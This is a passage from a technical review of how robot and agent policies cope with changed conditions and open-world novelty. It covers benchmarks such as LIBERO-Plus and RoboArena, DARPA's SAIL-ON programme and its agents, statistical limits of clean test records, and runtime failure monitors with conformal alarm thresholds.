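Scores on LIBERO-Plus rose quickly. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training data reached 69.6% overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, 2.1 points more than $\pi_{0.5}$, for a model that learns both to act and to predict how a scene will change. Most of the 2025 models had failed when the starting pose changed, but this model succeeded 96.2% of the time. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult for it.

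It also scored 91.2% on reworded instructions, though a policy can do well on this test even if it ignores its instructions. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes 381 trials of $\pi_{0.5}$ with targeted changes to the task. The robot repeated a familiar behaviour in 69% of them and followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%. For GR00T-N1.7, a newer model, the figures were 73% and 14%.

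*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tests combinations of object and location that are absent from the training data but no harder to reach, in order to distinguish a wrong choice of object from a lack of skill.

### Changing several factors at once

A real kitchen differs from the training kitchens in many ways at once, and the effect of two changes together does not follow from their separate effects. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ for the rate with both. If the changes acted independently, we would expect

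$$\frac{s_{11}}{s_{00}} = \frac{s_{10}}{s_{00}} \cdot \frac{s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

A robot that keeps 80% of its successes under a new lamp and 70% with a new camera position would keep 56% with both changes if their effects were independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials each, and found that the combined result was consistently worse than independent effects would produce.

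In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) test policies that drive a simulated car from camera images. They describe each situation by five factors: rural or urban surroundings, season, weather, day or night, and whether cars or animals are on the road. A policy trains on one combination, such as a rural road on a dry summer day with cars. It then drives in combinations that differ from this one in zero to three factors. Each condition gets 100 drives of up to about seven seconds, and a drive succeeds if no collision or other event ends it early.

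Moving from the country to the city lowered success by about 31% on average, as did moving from day to night. Success fell by about 10% when animals replaced cars and by about 7% in rain. Most changes of season had a mild effect, but going from autumn to spring lowered success by 85%.

Combined changes could lower success more or less than each change alone. City and night together lowered it by 29%, slightly less than either alone, while a change from spring to summer combined with nightfall lowered it by 81%. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make some edges easier to see at night.

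Which factors changed mattered more than how many. A policy that learned from driving images alone fell from 100% success to 63%, 56% and 49% with one, two and three changes. A policy that used image features from BLIP-2, a large network pretrained on pictures and text, averaged 89%, 88% and 90%. The BLIP-2 averages do not isolate the effect of adding changes, because each covers different conditions. The five factors allow 8 combinations that differ from the training condition in one factor, 24 in two and 34 in three, but the averages come from only five, seven and three of these. The three-change average includes a snowy winter day with animals on a rural road, where the policy succeeded 98.7% of the time, while the one-change average includes an urban summer day, where it succeeded 60.6% of the time.

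Following a single condition as changes are added is more informative. In the summer city, the BLIP-2 policy's success rate rose from 60.6% to 84.8% after nightfall. However, the policy would be hard to use in a real car because it needs about 2.4 seconds per decision.

### Moving to a new city

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested driving planners in new cities. A planner chooses how the car should move, using a description of the road and traffic instead of camera images. The learned planners had trained on traffic from North America and Singapore. Canevaro and colleagues turned drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 simulated scenarios, with many more pedestrians and cyclists, and ran five planners in them without further training.

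A second test kept the familiar locations but added errors to the car's acceleration and steering. Some errors were independent at each step, like jitter, while others lasted about half a second, like a gust of crosswind. The table gives scores out of 100, which combine safety, progress, compliance with traffic rules and comfort.

| Planner | Method | Familiar locations | New cities | Familiar locations, strong persistent errors |
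|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |

Four of the five planners scored within four points of each other in familiar locations, but their scores differed widely in the new cities. In Munich, Diffusion Planner's score fell 76% to 21.5. The planners also failed in different ways. The rule-based planner had few collisions but made only half as much progress as the human drivers, while Diffusion Planner had the most collisions.

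CaRL's lead is consistent with the compounding-error explanation, because reinforcement learning gives a policy practice in recovering from its own mistakes. But CaRL was the only planner in the test trained this way, and its training reward closely matches the test's scoring. Canevaro and colleagues do not establish how much the recovery practice and the matching reward each contributed.

Scores on the test also depend heavily on the scoring rules and the simulator. Under the original scoring, even the recorded human drivers got only 65 in the new scenarios, because the rules penalised safe manoeuvres in shared streets. Canevaro and colleagues loosened several limits, which raised the human score to about 90. In the results above, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the planner's car. When simulated vehicles did react, PLUTO's score in the new cities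 rose from 36.7 to 63.0.

### Continuing a pattern

The tests so far change the conditions of a task. Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation* that changes such as lighting and clutter mostly test interpolation within known kinds of variation. They propose testing policies for what they call inductive generalisation, the ability to work out a pattern and continue it.

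Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to stack two, three and four plates. Each new plate requires the same movement as the last, but one plate's thickness higher. A robot that has inferred this rule can stack five plates, or eight, while one that has only learned three heights cannot. Macaluso and colleagues' protocol tests this kind of generalisation by giving policies progressively harder versions of a task that lie outside the training distribution. Their approach follows tests of language models on longer sequences and larger counts than those in training.

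Researchers found that leading vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail, including policies that seem to cope with distracting objects and similar changes. They regard this failure as a separate problem from those that more data and larger models address.

In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could handle more objects than it had seen in training. They started with a policy that could put one cube in its place. In scenes with three cubes, it never completed the task, even when a script selected the next cube to move. They left this policy unchanged and trained two additions, one that chooses the next cube and one that adjusts the policy's observations and actions according to the cube's surroundings. After training with at most nine cubes, the system could handle scenes of up to thirty.

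The system can handle additional cubes because its description of a cube's surroundings stays the same size however many cubes there are. Thirty cubes therefore produce the same kind of input as nine. A policy that reads every cube separately gets an unfamiliar input each time a cube is added. The system did not have to learn this pattern, because its designers built it into the description. They also gave the system the position and goal of every cube, which a robot in a kitchen would have to work out from its cameras.

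### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect test result leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

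If a robot completes 300 trials without a failure, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a robot that does ten jobs a day would fail about once every ten days. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and it would take about 30,000 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but trials in the same room share a lamp, a floor and a set of cupboards. Suppose the 300 trials were split evenly among three kitchens, and that a robot that works once in a kitchen will nearly always work there again. The trials then provide a lot of evidence about those three kitchens, but only three observations about kitchens in general. With $n = 3$, the upper bound on the share of kitchens where the robot fails is 63%. Thirty homes, the number in a test of the robot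 model Helix 2.5, would lower the bound to about 10% if the robot succeeded in all of them. Testing in more places, with fewer trials in each, is therefore usually a better way to learn how a robot will perform in new ones.

Comparisons between policies have a similar problem. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) based its LIBERO-Plus results on a sample of 1,506 tasks with one trial each. At a success rate of 87%, the margin of error is about 1.7 points either way, so a two-point lead between policies tested on separate samples of this size could easily be due to chance. It helps to run both policies on the same tasks and count the tasks that only one of them completes. In one such comparison, the new policy completed 71 tasks with a changed camera that the old one failed, and the old one completed 9 that the new one failed, a split that chance would almost never produce.

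Most papers publish only average scores, which leave out details needed to test whether an improvement is statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues found that only 19.8% of claimed records on the LIBERO benchmark were certain to be significant whatever the unpublished details were. The others may still be real improvements, but the published scores are not enough to show it.

### Blind tests on real robots

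Simulation makes thousands of repeatable trials practical, but simulated cameras, friction and contact differ from the real ones. A high simulated score also doesn't show by itself whether a policy generalised or was trained on data close to the test. Policies trained on real recordings seem to generalise if they do well in SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot setups. One large model with broad pretraining scored 95.8% there, but Jiang and colleagues got 94.8% from small policies, one for each task, trained on 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the same simulator.

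Real trials avoid these problems but are slow, and the same scene is hard to recreate in several laboratories. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires matching conditions only within each comparison. An evaluator sets up any scene, chooses a task and runs two policies without knowing which they are, resetting the scene in between. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which did better.

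A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In its basic form, each policy has an ability $\theta$, and the probability that policy A beats policy B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

Atreya and colleagues also let task difficulty vary, including by policy. Otherwise, an easy task on which two policies both succeed would look like evidence that they are equally good. They collected 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven universities. To check the ranking, they also ran every policy on all the tasks. Their method came closer to the resulting order than a conventional test with fixed tasks.

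*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to four kinds of robot, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. It compared five VLAs with three general-purpose AI models used as robot controllers. The general-purpose models did about as well as the VLAs, but none of the systems completed tasks reliably.

The VLAs were also fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and ranked again. The rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, so a policy that does well on one robot may do badly on another. Performance without fine-tuning was a poor predictor of performance after it. The rankings also don't measure how often a robot fails, and the best policy may still fail at most tasks. On a walking humanoid, no fine-tuned policy completed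 any of the five tasks, though average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

### What a list of changes leaves out

All these tests, including those on real robots, depend on what somebody thought to try. The 3/n rule applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the trials. Suppose a share $q$ of a robot's jobs involves something that no tester considered. Its overall failure rate is then

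$$p = (1-q)\,p_{\text{listed}} + q\,p_{\text{unlisted}}.$$

The trials put a limit on the robot's failure rate in listed conditions, but they don't measure how often unlisted conditions arise or how often the robot fails in them. If the robot fails 1% of the time in listed conditions and 5% of jobs involve something unlisted, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. More trials in listed conditions would not narrow that range much.

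A published list of changes also becomes a weaker test of novelty over time, because developers can train on it. When Fei and colleagues trained a policy on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations that included the kinds of change on their own list, its success rate with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Such training is useful if cameras are likely to move, but the improvement doesn't show how the policy would handle a change that was not on the list.

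When evaluators choose their own tasks, as in RoboArena, the list of tasks becomes longer and harder to train for. But evaluators still choose only tasks that occur to them and are safe to try with an unknown policy. Research on open-world novelty goes further by hiding the changes from the system's developers until the test begins.

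## How open-world novelty is studied

SAIL-ON, the DARPA programme that treated novelty as a broken assumption, ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA selected ten teams to build agents (programs that observe a situation and choose what to do) and six teams to test them on changes the builders had not seen. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) calls this separation a firewall. Without one, researchers often test their own systems, so they know in advance what the test will contain. DARPA also required each agent to work in several domains, which made it harder to tailor an agent to one game.

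The agents had to cope on their own during the test, whereas makers of self-driving cars usually collect data from many vehicles, retrain the software and send out a new version. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, the military wants faster adaptation because troops face surprise moves by an adversary, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that the testers gave the agent teams a very small set of example novelties of different types, then used other novelties in the evaluation. The teams therefore knew roughly what kinds of change to expect.

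Most of the domains were games, including Monopoly, Angry Birds, and versions of Minecraft and Doom. Others included balancing a pole on a cart and recognising images and human activities. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military simulation.

### Eight types of novelty

The table gives chess examples from Holder and colleagues and Angry Birds examples from *NovPhy*, a set of tests that grew out of this research.

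| Type | Chess | Angry Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A pig or block has a new colour |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening | A fan blows objects to the right |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | A familiar updraught becomes stronger |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places | The slingshot is on the right instead of the left |
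| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece | Round wooden objects repel each other and attract other objects |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | Gravity pulls upwards |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The updraught now pushes objects down |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm starts once the first bird is gone |

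"Agents" here means other actors in the world, such as the second robot that lays the table in the eleventh kitchen. The boundaries between types are partly a matter of convention. The fan, the stronger updraught and the storm all push objects, but they belong to three different types. The types also don't indicate difficulty, since a new colour may need no response while a new direction of gravity changes every shot.

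### From familiar games to a hidden change

Before a trial, the agent trains on normal games or its engineers build it to play them well. The testers also prepare a baseline, a strong conventional agent with no special means of handling novelty. Both agents then play a series of games. At some point, without telling the agent, the testers introduce a change that lasts until the end of the trial. Musliner and colleagues call this pushing the "Red Button".

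After the change, both the baseline agent and the novelty-handling agent typically start to lose more often. The baseline's performance stays lower, while a good novelty-handling agent recovers and may even do better than before, because some changes create opportunities it can use. The novelty-handling agent also has to report the change as soon as it detects it. Testers repeat the trial many times, introducing the change at different points. The agent starts each trial without anything it learned in earlier ones.

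Three metrics describe detection:

- the share of correctly detected trials, in which the agent raises an alarm after the change and never before it
- the average number of games between the change and the alarm, counted over those trials
- the share of trials with a false alarm before the change

Judging a detector requires all three measures. Suppose a trial has 20 normal games followed by 40 changed ones, and an agent raises an alarm at random in 3% of games. The chance that it stays silent during the normal games is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, and the chance that it raises at least one alarm afterwards is $1 - 0.97^{40}$, or about 70%. It therefore gets about 38% of trials right without observing anything, but it also raises false alarms in 46% of trials, which reveals the problem. Musliner and colleagues saw this effect when they removed a partly random detector from their Angry Birds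 agent. The agent then had fewer false alarms but also fewer correctly detected trials.

Two further metrics describe how well the agent plays after the change. With $P$ for a measure of success, such as the share of games won, novelty reaction performance (NRP) and performance task improvement (PTI) are

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{baseline, before}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\text{agent, after}}}{P_{\text{agent, after}} + P_{\text{baseline, after}}}.$$

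Suppose the baseline wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. Then

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{0.60}{0.80} = 0.75, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.30} \approx 0.67.$$

The agent is playing at three quarters of the normal level, and twice as well as the baseline. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the agent and the baseline play equally well.

Either number can mislead on its own. If the baseline wins no games after the change and the agent wins 3 in 100, PTI is a perfect 1 but NRP is below 0.04. If the change is harmless and both agents keep winning 80% of games, NRP is 1, and only from the PTI of 0.5 can a reader tell that the agent did no better than the baseline. The testers also calculated NRP for the first tenth of the games after the change, and PTI for both the first and last tenths, to separate quick recovery from eventual recovery.

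### How HYDRA repairs its model

Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, describe an agent called HYDRA. Its designers write an explicit model of the world, with separate entries for the agent's actions, for sudden events such as a bird hitting a block, and for continuous processes such as the bird's flight. HYDRA uses the model to find a plan, and simulates the plan to predict the states that should follow. It then carries out the plan and compares the predicted states with the observed ones:

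$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \gamma^{i}\,\lVert s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{predicted}} \rVert, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

$C$ is an inconsistency score, and $n$ is the length of the recorded run. The factor $\gamma^i$ gives later states less weight because small measurement errors build up over time. HYDRA ignores scores below a threshold that its designers set by hand for each domain. In Angry Birds, it also checks for unknown objects and for rewards that differ from a neural network's predictions. It waits until a score has been too high for more than three games in a row, unless it sees an unknown object.

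HYDRA then searches for a repair to its model. The designers supply a list of permitted edits, such as adding a fixed amount to a number in the model. HYDRA tries each edit alone, then tries combinations. For each candidate, it simulates the old plan again and scores the mismatch between the new prediction and what happened. Once the score falls below the threshold, it plans its next actions with the repaired model.

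In a simplified example, a bird leaves the slingshot straight up at 20 m/s. The model uses a gravity of 9.8 m/s² and predicts the bird will rise $v^2/2g$, or 20.4 m. The testers have raised gravity to 12 m/s², so it rises only 16.7 m. Suppose each edit to the model changes gravity by 1 m/s² or launch speed by 1 m/s, and a prediction within 0.5 m is good enough. One edit is too few, because a gravity of 10.8 m/s² gives 18.5 m and a speed of 19 m/s gives 18.4 m. Making both edits gives 16.7 m, so the search stops.

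This repair changes the launch speed, which had actually stayed the same, and underestimates the change in gravity. The agent will still hit a stationary pig, because the path of a shot depends only on its angle and the ratio $g/v^2$, which is almost exactly right. The repair would fail only where timing matters, such as with a moving platform.

The approach needs little data because it keeps every part of the model that still works. *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) reports that it handled a class of novelties very quickly. Engineers can also read the repair, which is much harder with a change to a neural network. However, changing existing numbers can't add a mechanism that the model lacks. If the model doesn't include wind, HYDRA can at best imitate it by adjusting another number.

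Mohan and colleagues also assume that each trial has only one novelty, which arrives between games and persists. They argue that two independent faults at once are much rarer than one. That argument is reasonable for a machine that breaks down during use, but less so for a robot that moves to a new kitchen, where the light, the hinges and the floor may all differ at once.

### How Coltrane rewrites rules

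*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also tries to work out from a few observations what has changed. Holder and colleagues explain that it uses probabilistic program synthesis, which searches for small changes to the program that represents the world. This method can add a new rule, whereas HYDRA typically changes a number. Coltrane then searches through possible moves under the revised rules to find better ways of judging a position. Its developers demonstrated it on Monopoly and Doom.

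The probabilities matter because a few observations often fit several rules. Suppose someone has added a third die to Monopoly, but the agent sees only the total. A total of 11 has a probability of 2/36 with two dice and 27/216 with three, so seeing it multiplies the odds of the new rule over the old one by 2.25, but two dice remain possible. A total of 15 rules out two dice because they can't produce it. *Open-World AI*, by Coltrane's developer, Charles River Analytics, describes this ability to represent uncertain knowledge as central to the design.

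### People against programs in Angry Birds

*NovPhy* combined the eight Angry Birds novelties with five kinds of physical task: hitting a target with one force, hitting it with several, and making objects roll, fall or slide. The researchers designed each changed task so that the agent had to deal with the novelty and the solution to the normal version no longer worked. They tested 47 people and 11 programs. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved towards the end of a trial by people and by two versions of a deep reinforcement learning agent. The fixed version never changed its policy, while the adaptive one had an added component for handling novelty.

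| Type of novelty | People | Fixed agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95 | 65 | 79 |
| Agents | 85 | 6 | 73 |
| Actions | 78 | 7 | 56 |
| Interactions | 69 | 10 | 75 |
| Relations | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Environment | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| Goals | 78 | 7 | 45 |
| Events | 76 | 27 | 21 |

The adaptive agent had several advantages over the people. It got 40 changed tasks per trial while they got four, and the researchers told it when the novelty began. It beat them only on interactions, and that lead disappears if we compare the two after the same number of tasks. The people had the advantage of a lifetime of experience with falling and rolling objects, while the agent had trained only on the normal version of each task. The comparison therefore shows a difference in overall ability, but not whether that difference comes from better adaptation or better prior knowledge.

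The zeros came specifically from a tool the researchers supplied, which calculates how to aim at a target under normal conditions. The adaptive agent kept using this tool after the slingshot had moved and after gravity had reversed. It could learn to choose different targets but could not correct the tool. With reversed gravity, a program that shot at random solved 3% of tasks, more than any of the others. An adaptive component is therefore of little use when the broken assumption is in a part of the system it cannot change.

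People correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually in the first changed task. Among the programs that had to detect the change themselves, the best detected it in about 45%. These programs monitored their success rate for changes, which works poorly for a program that already fails most of the time.

### Reacting without detecting or explaining

Holder and colleagues report that in SAIL-ON, good performance after a change did not directly depend on detecting the change accurately. Some agents had no means of adapting but were unaffected because their method did not rely on whatever had changed. For example, an agent that looks at the slingshot before every shot does not need to detect that the slingshot has moved. Investigating a possible change also takes time away from the task, so a team has to decide how much time its agent should spend on detection.

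The results from human participants in *NovPhy* partly support this finding. When the updraught became stronger in the single-force task, participants adapted equally well whether or not they noticed the change, probably because they only had to adjust their aim slightly. In some other combinations of change and task, those who took longer to notice the change solved fewer tasks.

In the final phase of SAIL-ON, agents also had to characterise each novelty using the eight types. Holder and colleagues found that being able to do this did not significantly help agents adapt. One reason may be that a wrong explanation can lead to the right action, as in the bird example. A label such as "environment" is also much less specific than what an agent needs to know to aim.

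Musliner and colleagues' agent, OpenMIND, often managed without explaining the novelty. It stopped repeating actions that kept failing, and if an unfamiliar object was in the way, it tried to remove it. If it saw no pigs but the game had not ended, it shot at anything. Musliner and colleagues concluded that such general tactics are feasible and effective. They also noted that some random behaviour would get an agent past certain obstacles without detecting novelty.

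These tactics do little harm in a game but could be dangerous in a kitchen. A robot that removes unfamiliar objects from its path may break something valuable, and random movement near people is unacceptable. The lesson that detecting novelty matters little therefore doesn't apply to a robot that has to detect when it should stop.

### What counts as a large change

Boult and colleagues' definition of novelty needs a measure of difference and a threshold, and HYDRA sets both separately for each task. For pole balancing, the measure is the distance between the predicted and observed states, with a threshold of 0.009. For Angry Birds, it is the error in the bird's predicted maximum height plus 50 for each pig whose fate the model predicted wrongly. The threshold is 10, so one such pig is enough to exceed it. The designers chose these numbers to suit good play and the accuracy of their model.

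Mohan and colleagues also give a formal definition that avoids the problem. They define a novelty as any function that turns one environment into another by changing its states, the available actions, events outside the agent's control, the dynamics, the goals or the observations. This definition requires no measure of distance, but under it a new colour of pig and reversed gravity are equally novel. Holder and colleagues found no clear way to predict how hard a change will be, partly because this depends on the agent. Scores on different sets of novelties are therefore hard to compare.

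Holder and colleagues acknowledge that the firewall also makes it difficult for outside reviewers to check results, because it keeps the changes and the methods for generating them secret.

The choice of domains also limits how far the results apply to robots. Games provide a score, let a player start again after a mistake, and often identify the objects. In the Minecraft domain, HYDRA could detect a new kind of object by checking its name against a list, whereas a robot would have to infer that the object is new from camera images, usually with a statistical detector. Game environments also change at a definite moment, while a robot's gripper may wear out gradually.

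### Fixed strategies in games with new rules

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, ran tournaments before and after changing the rules to measure what happens when players don't adapt their strategies. These players resemble a deployed system that nobody can update in time.

Their main test used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Normally, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 points and the cooperator earns 0, while mutual cooperation earns 6 each and mutual defection 1 each. The researchers scored each match by relative success, so one player's gain was the other's loss. They ran 30 strategies under 20 changes to the points. Multiplying all the points by 100 had no effect because it left the incentives the same. When cooperating with a defector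 earned more points than defecting against a cooperator, cooperative strategies did best.

The average score across the changes differed significantly from the normal score, at the 99% level, for 27 of the 30 strategies. Scores varied most for strategies that always cooperated or always defected, and were much steadier for tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. The test can miss an effect when a strategy's gains from some changes and losses from others cancel out in the average.

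In a test of ten poker strategies and five rule changes, the player that acted at random had the highest average score after the changes. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes can't easily disrupt a strategy with no pattern. The random player may also have scored highest because the other strategies were weak. Even under normal rules, it ended with about 76% of the money against one of the two most elaborate strategies. The result is therefore poor evidence that randomness protects a competent player from rule changes.

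### Language-model agents whose strategies stop working

SAIL-ON's planning agents relied on models that people wrote for each domain. Language-model agents can take on many tasks without such a model, but they still make assumptions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents that do computer tasks by typing commands. Its method starts with a successful run and looks for an assumption the run depended on, such as having permission to save files in a certain folder. It then makes that assumption false but leaves the instruction and the test of success unchanged. It keeps the changed task only if the original solution fails and a new one works.

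On the largest of three test sets, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% when the tasks were changed. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded slightly more often than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much less often on the changed ones (61.9% against 74.7%).

The models struggled mostly to work out what had changed. When researchers used the instruction to tell them what had changed, but not how to deal with it, the models regained on average 71.7% of the lost success. Models that noticed a problem did not always diagnose it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the novelty in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to diagnose it in 78.5% and revise its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Weaker models more often repeated a command that had already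 failed.

This seems to contradict SAIL-ON's finding that characterisation helped little, but both results can hold if diagnosis is useful mainly when different causes require different responses. A bird that falls short needs a stronger or higher shot whether gravity or the launch speed has changed. A file that fails to save may need a new permission, more disk space or another folder, and the wrong remedy won't help. Similarly, a robot can correct a slight drift without knowing the cause, but to open a stuck cupboard door it may need to know whether the door is locked, blocked or hinged on the other side.

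Training can improve this kind of adaptation. Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary tasks, after which it solved 56.9% of the original test tasks but only 11.1% of the changed ones. When half of the training tasks were changed ones, it solved 27.6% of the changed test tasks and did about as well as before on the originals. Showing it the original and changed versions of the same tasks, and having it label each action (for example, as inspecting, diagnosing or revising), raised its success rate on the changed test tasks to 37.9%.

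The test is less open than SAIL-ON's, because the same automated method produced the changes for both training and testing. Its agents could also usually try another command after an error, while a robot that has dropped a jug can't try again with the same jug. Each task contained only one deliberate change, and the researchers discarded any change that GPT-5.5 never overcame.

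## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back to safety

In SAIL-ON, agents often coped with a change without detecting it, but losing a game did little harm because another followed. A robot holding a full jug, however, has to detect a problem before it drops the jug. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which turns what the robot senses or plans into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The robot then needs a fallback that it can carry out safely from its current state.

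### Scores for unfamiliar situations

Many scores measure how far the current input lies from the training data. Comparing raw images works badly, so a monitor usually compares features, the numbers that a neural network computes from an image in its inner layers. Let $e$ be the features of the current input, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the features in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is

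$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)}.$$

The covariance gives more weight to differences in features that varied little in training. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and a new input is 3 away from the average in both. The first feature contributes $(3/1)^2 = 9$ and the second $(3/5)^2 = 0.36$, so the distance is $\sqrt{9.36} \approx 3.1$, almost all of it from the first feature.

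Another approach is to train several policies on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. With $M$ policies $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and their average action $\bar f(x)$, the disagreement is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The policies in an ensemble agree on familiar inputs because they all fit the same recordings. On other inputs, each generalizes in its own way, so they can disagree. But they can also make the same mistake, for example if they all learned the same shortcut, and running $M$ large networks takes about $M$ times the computation of running one. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leaves ensembles out of its comparison because of this extra computation, but includes random network distillation, which needs less. In this method, one network keeps its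 random initial values and a second learns to copy its outputs on successful runs. When the two networks' outputs differ widely, the input is probably unfamiliar.

A monitor can also check whether a robot's successive plans are consistent with each other. With action chunking, these plans overlap in time if the robot plans again before it has finished a chunk. If a robot plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that uses this overlap.

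A policy that generates actions partly at random may plan to pass a chair on the left and then, quite sensibly, on the right. Comparing two single plans would therefore give false alarms. Sentinel draws many plans at each step and compares the two distributions. Let $\bar\pi_{ik}$ be the distribution of the overlapping actions as planned at step $ik$, and $\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}$ the distribution for the same moments as planned $k$ steps later. With $D$ for a statistical distance between distributions, the score after $j$ rounds of planning is

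$$\eta_{jk} = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big).$$

Adding up the distances lets the monitor detect a robot that constantly jitters slightly as well as one that suddenly switches plans. But the method requires a lot of computation. When Xu and colleagues ran it with 256 plans per step, it took 1.45 seconds per step on their hardware, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own score.

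That score, logpZO, comes from a network that learns to turn the robot's observations from successful runs into random noise. The network maps familiar observations to typical noise values but tends to map unfamiliar ones far from zero, so the squared distance from zero serves as the score.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A score of 3.1 has no meaning until we know what scores the robot gets in successful runs. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold from a sample of such runs. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs and note the highest score in each. To keep false alarms to at most 5% of successful runs, they set the threshold at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores.

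The argument needs only one assumption, which is that the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 99. If we sort all 100 scores, the new one is then equally likely to land in each of the 100 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, with $n$ runs and a false-alarm target of $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

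$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it holds even if the score is a bad one. Sentinel's score only grows during a run, so its final value is its highest and the guarantee covers every moment of the run.

The 5% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, a particular team's false-alarm rate typically differs from that average by about two percentage points. Under the formula, a 5% target requires at least 19 runs, but Agia and colleagues had only 10 for their real robot. With 10 runs, even a threshold set at the highest calibration score limits false alarms only to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

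A single threshold for the whole run can also be too crude. The kitchen robot's score may rise every time it grips a plate, and a threshold above that peak would miss trouble while the arm is moving through free space. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time. They split the successful runs into two groups and use one to calculate the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a scale $s(t)$ for its normal variation. For each run in the other group, they find the largest deviation above the average, in units of $s(t)$, at any moment. Conformal prediction then picks a width $h$ from these deviations, and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds

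$$\mu_t + h\,s(t).$$

*FailureSpot* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind to estimate when in a run a failure began.

All these guarantees limit false alarms in familiar conditions. They don't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy them. Agia and colleagues point out that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs as well as successful ones.

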